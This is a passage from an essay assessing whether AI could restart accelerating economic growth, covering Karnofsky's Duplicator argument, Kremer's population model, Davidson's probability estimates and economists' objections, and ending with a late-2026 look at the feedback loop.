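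Recent research on productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labor and capital, also favors jumps over smooth acceleration. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds that productivity rises by a roughly constant amount each year, not by a constant percentage, so percentage growth slows as an economy gets richer. An earlier version, *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023), found that the yearly amount stepped up around 1650, 1830 and 1930.

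Philippon suggests that such steps might arrive at random, with a probability of 0.5% to 1% a year. The chance of at least one step in 80 years would then be between 33% and 55%, but no previous step brought growth close to 30%. The Roots of Progress, a blog on the history of technology, criticizes the random model for not accounting for acceleration over the very long run. Philippon's research also does not test Roodman's equation directly, because GWP depends on population and capital as well.

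### The last two centuries as a "blip"

Karnofsky uses this history to answer one objection, a more modest use than the dates in the 2040s might suggest. The objection is that the world economy has grown by a few percent a year for two centuries and the world "simply doesn't change that fast", so predictions of transformative AI this century need extraordinary evidence. He replies that, after thousands of years of acceleration, the last 200 years could be a "blip" that ends when new technology restores the old feedback loop.

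He says this is a perspective on the burden of proof, not his main forecast of when AI will automate science. He also accepts part of the objection, agreeing that growth should already be picking up if an explosion were close. Because growth hasn't picked up in the richest countries, he is especially skeptical of dates before 2036.

The history is good enough for this limited purpose. Whether growth accelerated steadily or jumped, its rate has changed enormously before, so a few generations of stability are weak evidence that it never will again. But the same history is equally consistent with a slowdown, so it lowers the burden of proof for predicting explosive growth but doesn't make it likely.

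"Blip" is still a loaded word for the last two hundred years. They make up under 2% of the time since 10,000 BCE, but in Roodman's series the economy has grown about a hundredfold since 1820, which accounts for 6.6 of its 15.5 doublings. In a theory where growth depends on the size of the economy, doublings matter more than years, and by that measure the period is more than two fifths of the record. Total output did not grow at a steady rate throughout those years, though. Garfinkel thinks its growth rate kept rising until about the middle of the 20th century, so for GWP the pause in acceleration is closer to 70 years than to 200. Whether acceleration resumes depends on what caused the pause, and a curve fitted to GWP alone cannot identify the cause.

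## How copied minds or AI could restart accelerating growth

In *The Duplicator*, Karnofsky attributes the pause to the demographic transition, after which richer societies have fewer children instead of more. Before it, bigger harvests could feed more children, and more people had more ideas for increasing the harvest. His simplified example of this feedback loop starts with two people and two units of food. Each person has an idea that doubles the harvest, so there are eight units of food and soon eight people. Each of the eight then has an idea that raises the harvest by half, which is enough to feed 205 people. Growth speeds up even though each later idea raises the harvest by a smaller percentage.

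After the transition, extra output made people richer but no longer increased the population, and that broke the loop. In his report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson dates the break to about 1880 in developed countries.

To show how accelerating growth could restart, Karnofsky uses the Duplicator, a machine from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* that instantly copies anyone who walks in. The copies are adults with all the original's skills, so extra output could pay for more workers without the cost and delay of raising children.

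### The loop in numbers

In the post's worked example, 100 people produce 100 units a year, every 10 units pay for one copy, and new ideas raise productivity by 5% a year. The last column of this table shows the same economy without copying:

| Year | People | Output with copying | Growth | Output with 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | | 100 |
| 2 | 110 | 115.5 | 15.5% | 105 |
| 3 | 121.6 | 134.0 | 16.0% | 110.3 |
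| 4 | 135.0 | 156.2 | 16.6% | 115.8 |
| 5 | 150.6 | 183.0 | 17.2% | 121.6 |

Growth stays at 5% forever if the population is fixed, but it keeps rising if people can be copied, because more productive people can pay for more copies. With copying, growth passes 30% a year after 18 years and 100% after 46. Karnofsky himself compares copying with exponential population growth. His spreadsheet runs the exponential version for about 1,000 years without producing numbers too big to display, while the Duplicator version soon produces them.

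The example understates the loop in one way, because the copies don't raise the 5% productivity growth. If ideas increased in proportion to population, growth would pass 30% after 8 years and 100% after 14. But the example also leaves people nothing to live on, because ten copies at 10 units each use all 100 units of output. If people used only a fifth of their output for copies, and productivity still grew by 5% a year, growth would take about 51 years to reach 30%. The dates therefore depend heavily on invented numbers, although growth accelerates in every version.

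### Kremer's model

Michael Kremer's 1993 model of steady acceleration gives the historical loop a mathematical form. Output depends on technology *A*, population *P* and a fixed amount of land:

*Y* = *A* × *P*^*a*, with *a* between 0 and 1

Income per person is then *A* × *P*^(*a*−1), which falls as more people share the same land. Kremer assumes that population rises until income falls back to subsistence. If subsistence income is *m*, then *A* = *m* × *P*^(1−*a*), so population grows 1/(1−*a*) times as fast as technology. If *a* is two thirds, for example, a 1% improvement in technology supports 3% more people.

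He also assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, and that everyone can use the invention. Technology therefore grows at a rate *c* × *P*, where *c* measures how inventive people are. Putting the two assumptions together gives:

population growth rate = *c* × *P* / (1−*a*)

Doubling the population doubles the growth rate, which makes growth hyperbolic. Because income per person stays at subsistence, total output grows as fast as population.

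Kremer also tested the idea on five regions that developed in isolation. Davidson reports that their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE, which had a 1 in 120 probability of happening by chance. But five regions is a small sample, and the populous ones may have had other advantages, such as more plants and animals worth domesticating. Davidson lists the true explanation as an open question.

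Kremer's first assumption no longer describes rich countries, where income is far above subsistence and birth rates are low. Davidson discusses a model by Oded Galor and David Weil that explains the change. In the model, once technology advances quickly, education becomes more worthwhile, so parents choose to have fewer children and educate them better.

### Computers instead of children

Nobody expects a real Duplicator. In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, Karnofsky considers digital people instead and expects them to have an even larger effect. They could run perhaps thousands or millions of times faster than a human brain, or run slowly to save money. A digital person could make hundreds of copies of themselves to try different approaches to a problem, then keep only the most successful copy and duplicate it.

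Karnofsky considers whether digital people could keep the feedback loop going without bodies. They would need to do only the work required to make more computers, not every human job. They could design chips and solar panels and direct robots in mines and factories. More output would then pay for more computers, which would run more digital people.

PASTA fills the same role. It has to supply the ideas, and people or machines have to turn them into enough output to buy more PASTA. This makes PASTA a weaker starting point than the Duplicator, whose copies can do any job.

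### Steady growth needs more and more researchers

*The Duplicator* includes a simple table of the loop's history, with accelerating growth before the demographic transition, constant growth since, and accelerating growth again once people can be copied. The "constant growth" entry needs correcting, because in semi-endogenous growth models ideas get harder to find. Steady growth therefore requires a growing number of researchers, and growth slows if that number stops rising.

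Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of the research group Epoch AI use a standard version of this theory in *Explosive growth from AI automation*:

productivity growth rate = constant × (research effort)^λ / *A*^φ

Here φ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ allows for researchers getting in one another's way. For the growth rate to stay constant, the top and bottom of the fraction must grow equally fast. Productivity then grows at λ/φ times the growth rate of research effort. The best estimate of λ/φ for the US economy is about 0.32, so 1% annual productivity growth takes about 3% more research effort each year.

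In *One Cold Link*, Karnofsky summarizes a paper by the economist Charles Jones, who attributes only 0.3 percentage points of the roughly 2% annual growth in US living standards to population growth. The rest comes from sources that must eventually run out, such as rising education and a growing share of people doing research. Jones concludes that unless something dramatic changes, growth will eventually fall to about 0.3% a year. If population shrinks, living standards stop rising.

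Bringing more people into research could still postpone this somewhat. Fewer than 10 million people worldwide work as full-time researchers, and women made up less than 12% of US inventors in 2016. Jones also considers automated research, which could raise growth.

A corrected table looks like this:

| Situation | What extra output brings | Expected growth |
|---|---|---|
| Before about 1880 | more people, so more ideas | accelerating |
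| Since about 1880 | richer people, while research effort keeps rising for other reasons | roughly constant |
| Research effort stops rising | richer people only | slowing |
| Cheap copies of people, or AI that replaces them | more workers and researchers | accelerating, if returns are high enough |

This correction actually helps Karnofsky's claim that today's growth is temporary. It also makes stagnation the natural outcome if nothing like PASTA arrives.

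The last row depends on a condition that Erdil and Besiroglu derive. Suppose that 1% more machines and AI workers raises output by β%. If an economy puts 1% more into both research and production, productivity eventually rises by 0.32% and output by (0.32 + β)%. Growth accelerates if that sum exceeds 1, because output, which supplies the next round of inputs, then grows by a larger percentage than the inputs did. Copying every factory along with its workers should double output, which would make β equal to 1 and the sum 1.32. Growth would still accelerate if β were only 0.7, since the sum would be 1.02.

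The same arithmetic raises a problem for PASTA. If AI replaced researchers but humans still did all other work, only machinery could expand with output. Machinery's usual exponent is about 0.3, which gives a sum of 0.62, well short of 1. Automating research alone would therefore raise growth for a while without restoring the loop. To restore it, PASTA would also have to invent robots and software that replace most other workers. Karnofsky expects technology that powerful, but it is a step beyond automating research. Davidson likewise thinks explosive growth requires much faster automation across a very wide range of tasks, in production as well as research.

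### Davidson's estimates

Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether economics gives a good reason to dismiss forecasts of transformative AI this century, and Davidson concludes that it does not. His strongest argument is that many ordinary growth models, including some built to explain the steady growth of the 20th century, produce explosive growth once machines can replace human labor. This argument does not depend on the models being right about ancient history.

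He also tries to adjust Roodman's extrapolation to reflect that growth is slow today and that recent data is more relevant. This moves the median date for 30% growth from 2043 to 2093, with a 15% chance that growth never reaches that rate. Even the adjusted estimate doesn't account for the broken loop.

His headline figure is a more than 10% chance of explosive growth by 2100, but in an appendix he gives his best guess as about 30%. He sees a 45% chance of AI that can do any remote job by 2080. If it arrives, he sees an 80% chance that it tends to cause explosive growth and a 75% chance that no unexpected bottleneck prevents it, or 60% together. Multiplying 45% by 60% gives 27%, and other routes to explosive growth add a little.

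Davidson considers a slowdown somewhat more likely than explosive growth. He gives a probability of about 40% to growth in income per person averaging less than 1.5% a year, and about 25% to growth continuing at roughly its present pace. He warns that on another day he might put the probability of explosive growth as low as 15% or as high as 60%.

Other economists' forecasts were much lower. In a 2018 survey, experts' average estimate for growth in world income per person up to 2100 was 2.1% a year, and none gave an average above 6% even a 10% chance. But the survey did not mention advanced AI, and an average below 6% could still include a short period of explosive growth. Seventy years at 2% followed by ten at 30% averages about 5%.

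### The reviewers' objections

Dietrich Vollrath, a growth economist on Davidson's list of reviewers, put the chance of explosive GWP growth at about zero even if AI could replace humans in every task, but he put the chance of explosive productivity growth at about 20%. The estimates differ partly because many people would work less or retire early if each hour of work produced far more. People would also spend a growing share of their money on goods and services whose productivity grew slowly. Suppose productivity doubles every year in making one product and never improves in making another. People soon have all they want of the first, so they spend more of their money on the second, and average productivity growth falls toward zero.

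Davidson replied that average world income was only about a sixth of the US average, so the whole world could grow sixfold just by catching up. Countries might also want ever more military power, and people might pay for ever longer and healthier lives. Vollrath accepted that poverty elsewhere could delay his effect for a long time and that demand for health might have no limit. He also allowed that productivity might level off only at 100 or 1,000 times today's level. That is hard to reconcile with a probability of zero, since output could grow by 30% a year for almost 18 years before it was 100 times as large. His remaining objection is that shifts in spending could slow growth long before productivity reached any ceiling.

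Benjamin Jones, in *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, also thought 30% growth very unlikely. He distrusted the argument that growth has risen tenfold before and could do so again, because the ratio can be arbitrarily large if ancient growth was close to zero. It is safer to say that growth rose by about three percentage points. Davidson answered that an economist in 1600 could have used the same reasoning to dismiss 3% growth.

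Their disagreement over bottlenecks is more informative because it is quantitative. A farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours in 2018, yet farming has shrunk from about half of the economy to a couple of percent. Jones expects the tasks AI does well to shrink as a share of the economy in the same way. He calculated that if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks, income would rise by only 50%. Davidson used what he considered a standard value for how easily people substitute one thing for another and got a fourfold increase. Even a fourfold increase would sustain growth of 30% a year for only a little over five years, so longer explosive growth would require AI to keep automating the remaining tasks.

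Jones adds that pilots, doctors, lawyers and public employees would fight to keep their jobs. Davidson thinks resistance could seriously delay explosive growth, but that a single region could start it and others would then copy that region or fall behind. By the end of the exchange, Jones found a decade of 30% growth more plausible than a long period of it. A decade at that rate would make the world about 14 times richer and is enough to meet Davidson's definition of explosive growth.

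Anton Korinek questions GWP as a measure. His *Comments on GWP Growth* imagines humans and AIs trading from separate islands. The AIs' economy nearly doubles every year, but humans buy only a few of its services and pay more and more for energy, so human GDP barely moves. An AI takeoff with stagnant human GDP is one of Korinek's central scenarios. Karnofsky could be right that a deeply unfamiliar world is coming even if GWP never grew by 30% a year, but then we could learn little from economic history about when it would arrive.

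### Nine reasons it might not happen

Erdil and Besiroglu, whose work Open Philanthropy supported, assess nine objections and rate five of them "unlikely" to block explosive growth: regulation, scarce inputs such as land and energy, slow automation, AI that people cannot control reliably, and faulty GDP statistics. They rate the other four "very unlikely": unexpectedly hard research, a preference for human-made goods, the failure of earlier inventions to speed up growth, and physical limits.

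They consider a case where people insist that humans perform a quarter of all tasks, and other goods are poor substitutes for human-made ones. Output could still rise eightfold, which would count as explosive growth if it happened within eight years. Under assumptions they find more realistic, output could rise a thousandfold or more.

If nine obstacles were independent and each had only a 7.4% chance of blocking explosive growth, there would be about a 50% chance that at least one would block it. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the obstacles are not independent, since very capable AI would help to overcome all of them, and they put the odds of explosive growth at about even if AI can do nearly all human work. They cite Davidson's 30% as the comparable figure, but his estimate on that condition is 60%. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection*, Besiroglu gives 65%, while the economist Matt Clancy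 gives 10% to 20%. These people largely agree on what the models imply but disagree about how far to trust them in an economy that nobody has seen.

### The loop in late 2026

For AI to restart accelerating growth, more ideas must lead to more output, the output must buy more AI, and the AI must produce more ideas. There is now evidence for the last link, because AI systems are producing new research results, especially in mathematics. In 2021 Jones saw no sign that machine learning was close to taking over general thinking, and that part of his case looks weaker now. His point about experiments has held up better. Computers can check a proof on their own, but testing a theory in physics may require a new particle collider, which takes years to build however fast the AI is.

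The link from ideas to output is much weaker so far. World output still grows by a few percent a year, with nothing like the acceleration in Karnofsky's example. The economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of an approaching growth explosion in US data on wages, productivity and investment. Davidson reports that five of Nordhaus's seven tests found none, and the other two pointed to about 2100. But the data ended in 2014, before most of the relevant AI progress.

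Companies are buying a great deal of computing power for AI, but much of the money comes from older businesses and from investors who expect future profits. The feedback loop is complete only when the extra output from AI pays for the next round of computing power. Whether it does depends on what an AI worker costs. In one of Erdil and Besiroglu's models, the economy grows by more than 30% a year if it saves about a fifth of its output and an AI equivalent to a human worker costs about $15,000. If the AI needed ten times as much computing at the same prices, the economy would have to save everything it produced.

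Slow growth today is only weak evidence against a later explosion. Erdil and Besiroglu show that if AI automates the same number of tasks every year, most of the growth comes near the end, when the last bottlenecks disappear, so GWP growth could look ordinary for years whether or not they are right. Korinek suggests watching whether technology is steadily getting better at replacing labor across the economy, and in 2021 he saw no clear sign that it was. AI's research results are a reason to look again, but they come from a small part of the economy, and the loop requires automating nearly all of it.
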